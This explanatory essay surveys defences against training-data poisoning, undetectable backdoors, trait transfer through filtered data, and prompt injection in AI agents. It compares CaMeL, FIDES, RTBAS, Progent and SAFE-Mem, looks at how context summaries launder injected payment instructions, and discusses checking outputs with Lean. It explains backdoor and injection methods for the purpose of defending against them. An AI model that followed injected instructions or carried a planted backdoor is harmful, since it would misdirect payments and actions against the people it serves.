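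An answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on one graphics processor, though running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay. The more serious limitation is that all 500 voting models began as the same pretrained model. If somebody had poisoned the web text used to train that model, all 500 would have inherited the corruption.

Protecting pretraining itself would mean splitting the web text. The table shows the effect of splitting the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used to train their largest model, keeping to 20 tokens per parameter.

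| Models voting | Tokens for each | Size of each model | Poisoned documents that a unanimous vote withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 billion | 13 billion parameters | 0 |
| 25 | 10.4 billion | 520 million | 12 |
| 501 | 519 million | 26 million | 250 |

A guarantee against 250 documents would therefore require replacing one 13-billion-parameter model with 501 models, each far smaller than the smallest one in the experiment. Keeping all 501 at 13 billion parameters would take 501 times as much computation and 130 trillion tokens, nearly nine times the size of FineWeb, the web collection that Hu and colleagues drew on. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four powerful servers to train a model of only 1.3 billion parameters, so training 501 of those would occupy the same servers for more than six months.

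The guarantee is very cautious, however, because it assumes that one bad document can corrupt a whole model. In the 2025 experiment, even 100 could not. Suppose a developer trained only five models, and an attacker needed 250 documents to corrupt each one. To win a vote, the attacker would have to corrupt three models. That would take 750 documents if the attacker could predict which model each would train, or about 1,250 if a secret key determined the assignment. Each model would still have 2.6 billion parameters. This is only a calculation, and using five models would make the attack harder without ruling it out, but it might be a better tradeoff than the full guarantee.

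The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) had already suggested combining different models and training on different subsets of the data. It also called the field "immature" and warned that existing defences had significant limitations.

### When many parties train one model

Sometimes several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. For example, each hospital in a group can calculate how the model should change to fit its own patient records and send only that update to a central server. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the model.

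If a model is updated by averaging the changes that participants propose, a single dishonest participant can shift the result by any amount. Suppose four hospitals propose changing a parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, and a fifth sends −96. The average is −18.4, which would wreck the model. Peva Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 that no weighted average can withstand even one such participant.

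Byzantine-robust training replaces the average with a rule that dishonest participants can't shift as easily. The median of the five proposals, for example, is 1.0 whatever the fifth hospital sends. Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, picks the update closest to its neighbours, and it needs more than 2f + 2 participants to tolerate f dishonest ones. All such rules need an honest majority, because if most of the updates are hostile, the honest ones look like the outliers.

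They also need honest updates to resemble one another. Hospitals with different patients send different updates, so a rule that discards unusual ones may discard those from the only hospital that treats a rare disease. An attacker can hide within the same variation by sending updates that are only slightly wrong but always in the same direction.

Honest participants can also have poisoned data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites an experiment in which poisoned examples, less than 10% of the training data, were spread among honest participants. The backdoor worked more than 85% of the time, and defences built to catch malicious participants missed it. Every participant had followed the rules and correctly reported what its data implied. An honest majority offers even less protection for text from the open web, where one person can run a thousand accounts.

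### Backdoors that nobody can find

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that it can be impossible in practice to find the damage from corrupted training data by examining the finished model.

Suppose a bank hires a contractor to train a model that approves loans. The contractor adds a hidden step that reads the least important digits of an application as a message and a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. The contractor holds the secret key and can get any application approved by adjusting a few digits. Nobody else can find an input that triggers the backdoor without forging a signature, so the bank can test the model for years without discovering it.

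Somebody who read the model's parameters might still notice the signature check. For one simple family of models, which begin with randomly chosen numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide the backdoor from such a reader too. The contractor picks the numbers so that they conceal a pattern, and telling them apart from truly random ones would require solving a problem related to the lattice problems behind post-quantum encryption. The bank could then inspect both the parameters and the training data without finding the backdoor.

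The proof requires those cryptographic assumptions and assumes that the attacker controls the training, or at least its random choices. Someone who only posts documents on the web has much less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that such an attacker cannot hide a backdoor with the same strength if the secret rule enters the model only through the labels on training examples.

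If training on labelled examples teaches a model the attacker's rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

The defender still has to get the examples, which must include inputs that trigger the backdoor. Kaneko says these usually come from deliberate testing or from investigating an attack that has already happened. A developer who had the 250 poisoned documents could delete them and retrain. The result shows that no cryptographic barrier protects a backdoor of this type, but it doesn't help a developer who doesn't know the backdoor exists.

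Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues showed how to do this for problems where the right answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Suppose the right answer is always 3 times the input, and the model is correct everywhere except at 7, where a backdoor makes it answer 100. To get the answer for 7, the user picks a random number, say 5, runs the model on 7 + 5 = 12 and on 5, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The model answers 36 and 15, and the difference is 21, which is correct. The backdoor isn't triggered because the input is never 7. Repeating this with other random numbers guards against hitting a bad input by chance.

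The method needs no access to the model's parameters, but it depends on knowing the general form of the right answers, which nobody knows for a language model's replies. The nearest practical equivalent is further training on clean data, and experiments with language models have given conflicting results on how well that works.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspection can also miss harm that isn't visible in any single example. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although its training data never mentioned them.

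Cloud and colleagues explained this by the two models' shared starting point. If a student begins with the same parameters the teacher had before it acquired the trait, learning to imitate any of the teacher's output pulls the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The effect nearly vanished when the two models came from different families, so developers could avoid it by generating training data with an unrelated model. The 2026 paper's title gives another explanation, that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't say how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues had also seen the effect in models fine-tuned through that service.

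Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, built an attack that works across model families. They told a teacher model to love some target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday questions very briefly. Then they deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the teacher replied "A software intermediary." Student models from several other families still began to name the target as their favourite after being fine-tuned on these answers.

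The attack survived 11 defences applied to the training data. In one, an AI model given an exact description of the attack removed any suspicious example. In another, a model rewrote every answer in different words. The attack's success rate varied widely between student models. With Ronald Reagan as the target, it was 96% on one and 6% on another.

Most of these datasets contained only poisoned examples, and adding clean ones weakened the attack. Unlike the 250-document backdoor, this attack depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, not the number. An attacker would therefore need to supply most of a fine-tuning dataset, which is plausible for a company that sells such data but much less so for a stranger posting comments.

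*Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes applying the idea behind voting to this problem by training the student on several teachers instead of one. A quirk that only one teacher has should then have less effect on the student, though several teachers with the same quirk would still pass it on.

Draganov and colleagues had some success with questioning the finished model, but less when a password activated the trait. They recommend combining provenance records, checks on the dataset as a whole and tests of the trained model. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data and that checking each command before an agent runs it is more practical. The harmful command has to appear at that point, whatever triggered it.

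## Can an AI agent act safely on text it cannot trust?

An AI agent reads text from strangers, such as emails, web pages and documents, and acts with the permissions of the person it works for. Prompt injection therefore does more harm in an agent than in a chatbot. A chatbot that follows a stranger's instructions writes something it shouldn't, while an agent may send money or delete files.

### Commands and data in one stream

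Programmers knew this kind of mistake long before language models. Many websites look up a customer by building a command in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, that includes whatever the customer typed. If the typed text contains SQL, the database has no way to separate it from the programmer's command, so it may run both. Security specialists call this SQL injection.

Programmers can prevent this by fixing the command's structure before the data goes in. The program first sends the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the balance of the customer named ?". The database works out the command's structure and only then receives the text that fills the gap. It compares whatever the customer typed with the names on file and never runs it, so nobody has to recognise hostile text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty,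 Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in other old bugs of this kind, where attempts to detect bad input failed and separating commands from data by structure worked.

The cure for SQL injection works because SQL has a grammar, so a program can specify exactly which part of a query is the command. Ordinary language has no such grammar. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next from all of them. A developer can put markers around the email and tell the model to treat it as data, but the markers and the warning are just more text, which the model may ignore. Raghavan and Schneier point out that the design provides no way to mark some tokens as more privileged than others.

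David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt. The centre thinks "there's a good chance" that prompt injection attacks will never be eliminated, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. It advises organisations to concentrate on reducing the damage, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports.

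Developers also train models to ignore injected instructions. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. Newer models may do better, but a low success rate per attempt gives little protection when attackers can keep sending emails. Defences that train a model to resist injected instructions, or that filter its input, have failed against attackers who adapt to them.

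### A planner that never reads the email

The alternative is to assume that any model that reads untrusted text may follow the instructions of whoever wrote the text, and to design the rest of the system so that this does little harm. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison suggested one such design, which uses two models. A planner receives the user's request and the list of available tools, but no untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program passes material between them.

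Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a manager.

1. The planner asks for the emails. The program fetches them, stores them under a name such as *emails*, and tells the planner only the name.
2. The planner asks for a summary of *emails*. The quarantined model writes it, and the program stores it as *summary*.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool with the manager's address and the name *summary*, and the program fills in the text.

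Nothing in the emails can change the recipient or add a step, because the planner never saw them. It can still spoil the summary.

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) presents an early system of this kind and proves that untrusted information can't influence its sequence of steps, a property adapted from noninterference.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses the planner to turn the user's request into a short program. A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against a policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both CaMeL and a Microsoft system called FIDES to Willison's pattern.

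Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES. It gives every piece of data one label for integrity, trusted or untrusted, and one for confidentiality, such as the set of people who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces gets the join of their labels, as in Denning's scheme for variables. An ordinary program then applies two rules before a tool runs:

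- An action with consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of it.
- A message may go out only if everyone who will receive it may read everything in it.

FIDES hides data from the planner only when showing it would lower the planner's own label. Some tasks depend on that hidden data. If a user says "add a meeting to my calendar if one of these emails asks for one", the planner needs to know whether any of them does. FIDES lets it query the quarantined model and restricts the reply to yes or no. An email's sender can still cause a wrong answer, but a one-bit reply cannot carry instructions. The label records that the value is only a yes or no, so the policy may accept it where it would refuse free text.

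Unlike Wu and colleagues' system, FIDES aims for a weaker guarantee than noninterference. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls may learn something about the hidden data. Costa and colleagues thought noninterference would forbid nearly every useful action once the agent had read something sensitive.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single model and is designed to stop one bad email from tainting everything after it. Before each action, a screener estimates which parts of the history the action needs. The system takes the most restrictive label among those parts, hides everything more restrictive, and prompts the model for its next step. If the label is too restrictive for the action, the user has to confirm it. The screener is a machine-learning model and makes mistakes, but these cause unnecessary confirmation requests or failed tasks rather than breaches, because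 the agent can't act on text hidden from it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent to a list of permitted actions, in the tradition of least privilege, and doesn't label data. Before the agent reads anything else, a language model turns the user's request into rules such as "may send chat messages, but only to Alice". A conventional program then checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any they don't allow.

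The agent may learn during its work that it needs another tool, so the language model can propose new rules. By then it may have read hostile text. Progent therefore passes each proposal to a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of actions that the old rules P allow, and A(P′) the set under the new ones, the solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent automatically adopts new rules that only remove permissions. Someone has to approve any other change. Only 6% of the proposals in Shi and colleagues' tests needed approval.

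### Paying for twenty chairs

Suppose an agent handles payments for a business that has ordered 20 chairs at $100 each, and an invoice for $2,000 arrives by email with a bank account number on it. Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, the agent's integrity level falls as soon as it reads the email, so it can no longer pay anyone. This is safe, since the sender could be a fraudster, but it also stops the agent from paying genuine invoices.

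Hiding the invoice from the planner keeps the planner's integrity level high, so it can still call the payment tool. But the account number that the quarantined model extracts from the invoice is still untrusted. If the policy lets an untrusted number fill the account field, whoever wrote the email can choose which account gets paid. If it doesn't, the agent must get the number from a trusted source.

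Most companies already have a register of suppliers whose bank details an employee has checked. A small program takes the order number from the invoice, finds the supplier on that order, and compares the invoice's account number with the one in the register. If they match, it returns the register's number as a trusted value. If they don't, it returns nothing and the payment stops. This meets Clark and Wilson's rule C5, which requires a valid change or none. It is also an endorsement, since an untrusted number leads to a trusted one through a check that people can read and test.

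The rest of the payment can work the same way.

| Part of the payment | On the invoice | Where the payment procedure gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A name and logo | The purchase order |
| Account | A bank account number | The register's entry for that supplier |
| Amount | $2,000 | The price on the order times the chairs the warehouse counted |
| Reference | Free text | The invoice, copied as plain data |

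If the program checked only that the account number appeared somewhere in the register, a supplier could send an invoice and be paid for another supplier's chairs. The purchase order prevents this, because someone inside the company wrote it before the invoice arrived.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) generalises this field-by-field treatment in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*. Each field of an action needs its own authority, and a check can release an untrusted value into one named field only. The action itself also needs a single-use permission, so a second copy of the invoice can't trigger a second payment. In 400 test runs, coding agents completed 231 tasks safely and no unauthorised action got through. Santos-Grueiro makes no claim about the quality of the work.

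Another recent design, *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), moves the check into a programming language. The agent acts by writing Haskell programs, and the system refuses to run any program that breaks the language's type rules. In the paper's example, an agent compiling a bibliography may write only entries of type "Trusted" to the file, and only a lookup in a recognised database can produce them. A payments department could similarly define a type of account number that only the register can supply. Zhou and colleagues report that agents completed more benchmark tasks this way than with CaMeL.

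Even with these safeguards, someone has to check facts outside the system. When a supplier changes banks, the new account number will probably arrive by email, so an employee has to confirm it by calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had. The agent must not be able to change the register of supplier accounts after reading its mail, or the check would compare the invoice with details copied from that invoice.

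### What the protection costs

Researchers have tested these systems mostly on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and workplace chat. AgentDojo combines these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases.

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | None of the kind it covers | 77%, against 84% without it | About 2.8 times the tokens |
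| FIDES | None, against 152 without it | 50%, against 84% without it | Extra model calls |
| RTBAS | None that broke its policy | 7% to 10% fewer | 1.9 to 2.2 times the tokens |
| Progent | 1.0%, against 39.9% without it | About the same | Extra model calls to write and update rules |

The rows are not comparable because the teams used different models and counted differently. The CaMeL figures, which Narisetty and colleagues report, come from runs under attack, while the task figures for FIDES and RTBAS come from runs without an attack. The FIDES figures are averages of the rates that Costa and colleagues published for OpenAI's GPT-4o in the four settings.

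The drop from 84% to 50% of tasks completed is large, though Costa and colleagues call it modest. A simple agent under the same checks completed only 42%, so the hiding and quarantining recovered some of the lost tasks. FIDES did better with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, finishing 16 percentage points more tasks than the simple agent under the same checks. Some of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o mixing up the names of hidden values, which better models should do less often.

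Other losses won't go away with better models. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which the checks exist to prevent. Zhong and colleagues found the same problem in the workplace chat tasks, where agents often have to act on what a website says. Completion rates on these tasks fell to 33% with one screener and 22% with the other. They consider such tasks inherently unsafe without a user's confirmation. Their experiment skipped every suspicious action instead of asking, so a user willing to answer questions would have got more done. But a user who has to answer too many may start approving everything.

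The checks also don't test whether an action is sensible. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. With FIDES, the agent saw one large amount and changed the password without looking at the payment's hidden description. The policy allowed this because the amount was trusted data.

Every system that uses labels depends on someone assigning them correctly. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. This tests the mechanism cleanly, but a company deploying an agent has no list of the fields attackers will use. In one RTBAS test, the system missed a possible injection because the text was in something the user had written, which the system counted as trusted. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted, so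 a programmer's oversight creates a vulnerability, whereas the opposite default would only block a task.

Progent avoids labelling errors, but its rules can be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises it because people make errors when they write policies by hand, and because hostile text in a tool's output may lead the update step to loosen those policies. The solver detects the loosening, but this helps only if whoever approves changes is paying attention. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every change automatically, which produced the 1.0% in the table. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. On a second benchmark, Progent cut successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled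 those of the tools the task needed.

### A test with an attacker who adapts

AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, so a good score shows resistance only to attackers who don't know about the defence. Narisetty and colleagues warn that earlier defences inside the model also looked strong on fixed tests. They therefore repeated Progent's evaluation and added an attack designed for it, which targets the model that writes Progent's rules.

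Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, served as both the agent and the writer of Progent's rules in a test of eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, all run three times. Progent cut the ordinary attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

That last result is ambiguous, as the team acknowledges. Disguising the attack's purpose from the rule-writing model probably also made it less persuasive to the agent, so the figure could reflect either a weak attack or a strong defence. The averages also cover only two of the three settings, because no attack worked in the simulated office even without Progent. The team works for LaunchSafe, a company building security products on this approach.

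Progent's drawbacks were greater than in Shi and colleagues' tests. Under attack, the agent finished 27.1% of its tasks with Progent, compared with 45.2% without it, and made about 15 times as many calls to the model per task. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the rules, and a model as small as Qwen2.5-7B probably wrote worse ones.

Narisetty and colleagues conclude only that the result is consistent with outside enforcement being harder to attack. There is reason to expect this, because an attacker can try endless wordings to find one that a filter misclassifies. To get past Progent's check, the attacker has to reach the goal through actions the rules already allow, or persuade someone to change the rules. Narisetty and colleagues haven't yet tried an attack that stays entirely within the permitted actions.

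### When the agent summarises or remembers

Checking an agent's actions requires knowing who asked for them, and agents tend to lose this information over time. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long conversation approaches the limit, the software running the agent has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents. In every case, the summary took the place of the user's latest message. Any system that derives permissions from what the user asked for will then treat the summary as the user's words, including whatever it repeats from strangers' emails.

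In one of their examples, Progent blocked a transfer requested in a stranger's text. The summary listed the blocked transfer as unfinished, and Progent's next set of rules allowed it. The solver didn't prevent this because the rules were newly written for what looked like a new request. Progent's own software writes its rules once per session, but Fei and colleagues changed it to write them for every request because the agent completed only 12% of users' later tasks with fixed rules, compared with 68% with fresh ones.

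In another of their tests, which is close to the purchasing case, the user has stated which account should receive the rent, and a document the agent reads gives a different one. When Progent worked from a leading model's summary, it accepted the document's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another. When it worked from the user's own words, it never accepted the document's account. The summarising models were fairly good at flagging text that contained instructions, but they rarely flagged a plain account number, which looks the same whether it is genuine or not.

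Fei and colleagues proved that no cleverer reader of text can escape this. Let p_L be the probability that a system allows a payment to the account in a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it allows one to the account in an attacker's record. If the system sees only the text and not who wrote it, then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between genuine and forged records, which is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine records, it also accepts at least 85% of forged ones. If an attacker copies the usual format perfectly, the distance is 0 and the system accepts forged and genuine records equally often.

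The remedy is to record who wrote what. Each message from the user gets an authentication code when it arrives. At every summary, a program copies those messages unchanged, and a gate checks their codes and order and confirms that none is missing. The part of the system that sets permissions reads only the user's messages, while the agent works from the summary. If any check fails, the agent is not allowed to act. In 40 attacked runs with this gate, no attacker's action went through. The gate can't help when the user lets a document supply a value, as in "pay the amount on the invoice". Telling a forged document from a genuine one requires authenticating its source.

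Memory that lasts between conversations has the same weakness over a longer period. An agent might read on a website that the company has approved a certain supplier, store the claim, and weeks later treat it as the company's own decision. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, give each stored claim a kind, which describes what the claim would do if the agent adopted it, and an authority, which depends on where it came from. Both use the same scale, which runs from a mere description, through attributes, preferences and rules, up to permissions. A claim c can serve only at the lower of the two:

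λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c)),

where κ is the kind and α the authority. "This supplier is approved" is a permission by kind, but a website has only the authority to supply descriptions. The agent may therefore report that the website says so, and may not act as if the company had said it.

Like the low-water mark, the system gives anything derived from several sources the authority of the weakest one. An answer that the agent wrote with a web page in its context goes into memory as a description. A claim gains authority only when the user explicitly asks the agent to remember it, and then only up to the level the request implies.

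On a benchmark of poisoned memories, this defence cut the success rate of attacks on an agent using GPT-5.6-terra from 26.7% to 2.6%. The agent also answered 86.3% of questions about things the user had asked it to remember, up from 75.9%. A stricter defence let through about as few attacks (2.7%), but the agent recalled only 9.6% of what it should have. Li and colleagues track what a claim may do as well as where it came from, because refusing everything from outside makes memory nearly useless.

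### Do the principles of the 1970s suffice?

Raghavan and Schneier are sceptical of remedies like these because they think every proposed fix opens a new route for injection. They say that using separate models, for example, doubles the attack surface. They also argue that an AI system can't verify its own integrity, because the verifier relies on the same corruptible machinery. They think an agent can be fast, smart or secure, but at most two of the three.

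The opposing camp holds that security engineers had worked out the answer by 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles. These included checking every access, giving each program only the privileges it needs, refusing access by default and keeping the checking mechanism small. Narisetty and colleagues cite a proposal that agents should adopt this list directly, and they describe CaMeL, FIDES, RTBAS and Progent in terms of Biba's rules and the reference monitor. On this view, the model is an untrusted program like any other, and instructing such programs to behave has never made them safe.

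For actions, the evidence favours the older principles. A second model gives attackers another target, but the quarantined model has no tools, so corrupting it gains them only a bad summary or a wrong yes or no. The verifier can also be an ordinary program. One that compares an account number with the register doesn't interpret English, so persuasive text has no effect on it. Raghavan and Schneier's trade-off appears in the measurements as unfinished tasks and extra tokens, though the results with o1 suggest that the trade-off shrinks as models improve.

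The planner is the main weakness in the case for the older principles. FIDES assumes that the model is trustworthy, and Wu and colleagues assume that it is trustworthy as long as it reads only trusted text. A model with a backdoor from poisoned training data would break both assumptions, and its plan would still be labeled "trusted". The payment procedure would still be safe, because it takes the account and the amount from the company's own records. A general assistant that may email anybody about anything has no such records to check against, so its protection is only as good as its list of permitted actions.

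The disagreement is partly about what "the architecture" means. If it means the language model, Raghavan and Schneier are probably right that it doesn't permit integrity, and the NCSC agrees. If it means the whole system around the model, integrity is possible for actions whose important details somebody can check.

A false answer is a much harder case. Suppose the manager asks the agent which of three firms makes the most durable chairs. One firm's website contains invented test results or text written to sway a model, and the agent recommends that firm. The agent has called no forbidden tool and sent nothing to anyone but the manager. CaMeL explicitly excludes such cases from its goals, and so does Progent, which also excludes attacks that only sway a choice among legitimate options. The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested doesn't check replies to the user because it treats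 them as having no consequences.

FIDES could accurately label the answer untrusted, but nearly every answer that drew on the web would get the same label, true or false, and readers would soon ignore it. Li and colleagues do better by making the agent attribute the results to the firm instead of stating them as facts. The manager then knows whom to doubt, but still doesn't know whether the chairs will last. Attribution also doesn't catch an answer that is wrong because the model misread an accurate page.

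Here Raghavan and Schneier have the stronger case. They ask for "semantic integrity", which would cover the interpretation of data as well as the data itself, and nothing from the 1970s supplies it. Defenders of the older principles can fairly reply that those principles were never meant to provide it, since Biba left a program's own mistakes to verification and Clark and Wilson left the meaning of "valid" to human certifiers. But that doesn't help the manager, who is about to order 20 chairs. The order will pass every check, because a person with the authority to buy chairs has asked for them.

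## Can an AI output be checked without trusting the model that produced it?

Raghavan and Schneier ask how to checksum a thought, and then, "How do you sign semantics?" Neither is literally possible, because checksums and signatures cover strings of bits, whatever the bits mean. But people often don't need to inspect the thinking. For some problems, checking the answer is enough, whoever or whatever produced it.

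Suppose an untrusted program has to factor 1,000,036,000,099 and returns 1,000,003 and 1,000,033. Finding these factors by dividing by each prime in turn would take 78,499 divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication. The check is equally convincing whether the program was buggy, hostile or lucky. It shows that the answer is right, whereas a matching hash shows only that nobody has altered it.

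### Checkers and certificates

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) turned this into a general method. A grant summary on Grantome describes such checking as a compromise between proving a program correct, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

Let P be a program that is supposed to compute a function f, and let x be the input. The checker may run P as often as it likes, on x and on other inputs. For a number k that the user chooses, Blum and Kannan required that:

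- if P is right on every input, the checker accepts P's answer on x with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ;
- if P(x) ≠ f(x), the checker rejects the answer with at least that probability.

They left the verdict open when P is right on x but wrong elsewhere. They also required the checker to take much less time than the fastest known program for f, not counting P's running time. Otherwise a programmer could "check" P by solving the problem again in the same way, with the same mistake.

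Their best-known example checks a program that decides whether two networks of points and lines are the same except for the names of their points. A "no" is harder to check than a "yes" because nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every pair of different networks. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, renames its points at random, and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the two networks differ, a correct program says yes exactly when the coin picked the first one. If they are the same, the renamed copy gives no clue to which one the coin picked, so the program can only guess. After 20 rounds, a program that wrongly answered "no" has about a one in a million chance of escaping detection.

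The checker gets all its evidence from the program it is testing, but the program can't fool it because the program controls neither the coin toss nor the comparison. Raghavan and Schneier's objection that a corrupted system can't verify itself applies to a system that also judges its own output.

A certifying algorithm supplies the evidence itself, as a certificate that a much simpler program can check. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. Dividing both numbers by 21 shows that it is a common divisor, but not that it is the greatest. A certifying version also returns −3 and 7, for which

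−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left-hand side, so it divides 21 and can't be larger than 21.

George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same approach to software from strangers in 1996 and called it proof-carrying code. The recipient publishes a safety rule, for example that a program must never read outside its own memory. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the rule. The recipient's computer works out from the program what must be true for the rule to hold, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that. If somebody alters the program on the way, the check either fails or shows that the altered program is safe too. The recipient therefore needs no signature and doesn't have to trust the supplier. For small programs that filter network traffic, the check took 1 to 3 milliseconds and had to run only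 once. Nobody could have supplied such a proof for the CrowdStrike software that crashed in 2024, because it read outside its bounds.

Many questions have no known short certificate, meaning a proof that makes the answer quick to check. A delivery company can easily check that a proposed route visits every customer, but nobody knows a quick general way to check that no shorter route exists.

### Proofs that a program can check

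Some of AI's mathematical results are as easy to check as the two factors. In 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that polynomial maps of a certain kind can always be undone by another polynomial map. To confirm a counterexample, it is enough to check that the map is of the right kind and sends two different points to the same place. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* describes the checking as quick and the search as difficult. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* stresses how simple the counterexample is.

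Most theorems need a long argument, and mathematicians increasingly write these arguments in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows from axioms or earlier results, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, found with Anthropic's Claude model. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, more than any person could read. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

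Models can also write the proofs, which was the laborious part of proof-carrying code. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. The main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original. This is what a user most needs to know, though the theorem would also hold for a program that left its input unchanged.

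### The withdrawn manuscripts

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten new results that the company released in August 2026, each with a Lean certificate. Its release of 6 October was much larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of problems, but was less thoroughly checked. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the release itself, about 42% of the main results had a formal version.

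OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two used. The Xena Project confirms that none of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel is good at catching such mistakes, because a step that depends on the wrong sign doesn't follow from the one before. OpenAI had warned that results without formal versions might contain errors, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), and it revised 14 other manuscripts at the same time.

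The rest may be mostly right. thezvi argues in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model must be fairly good at checking its own work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found many more if it weren't. That is some evidence, but it depends on people reading the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Xena Project, looked at 30 manuscripts near his own field and found only one with a formal proof.

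### What Lean leaves to people

A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a bank wants to prove that no withdrawal can make a balance negative, and a programmer stores balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 100 − 300 = 0. The theorem is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it even for a program that lets a customer with $100 withdraw $300.

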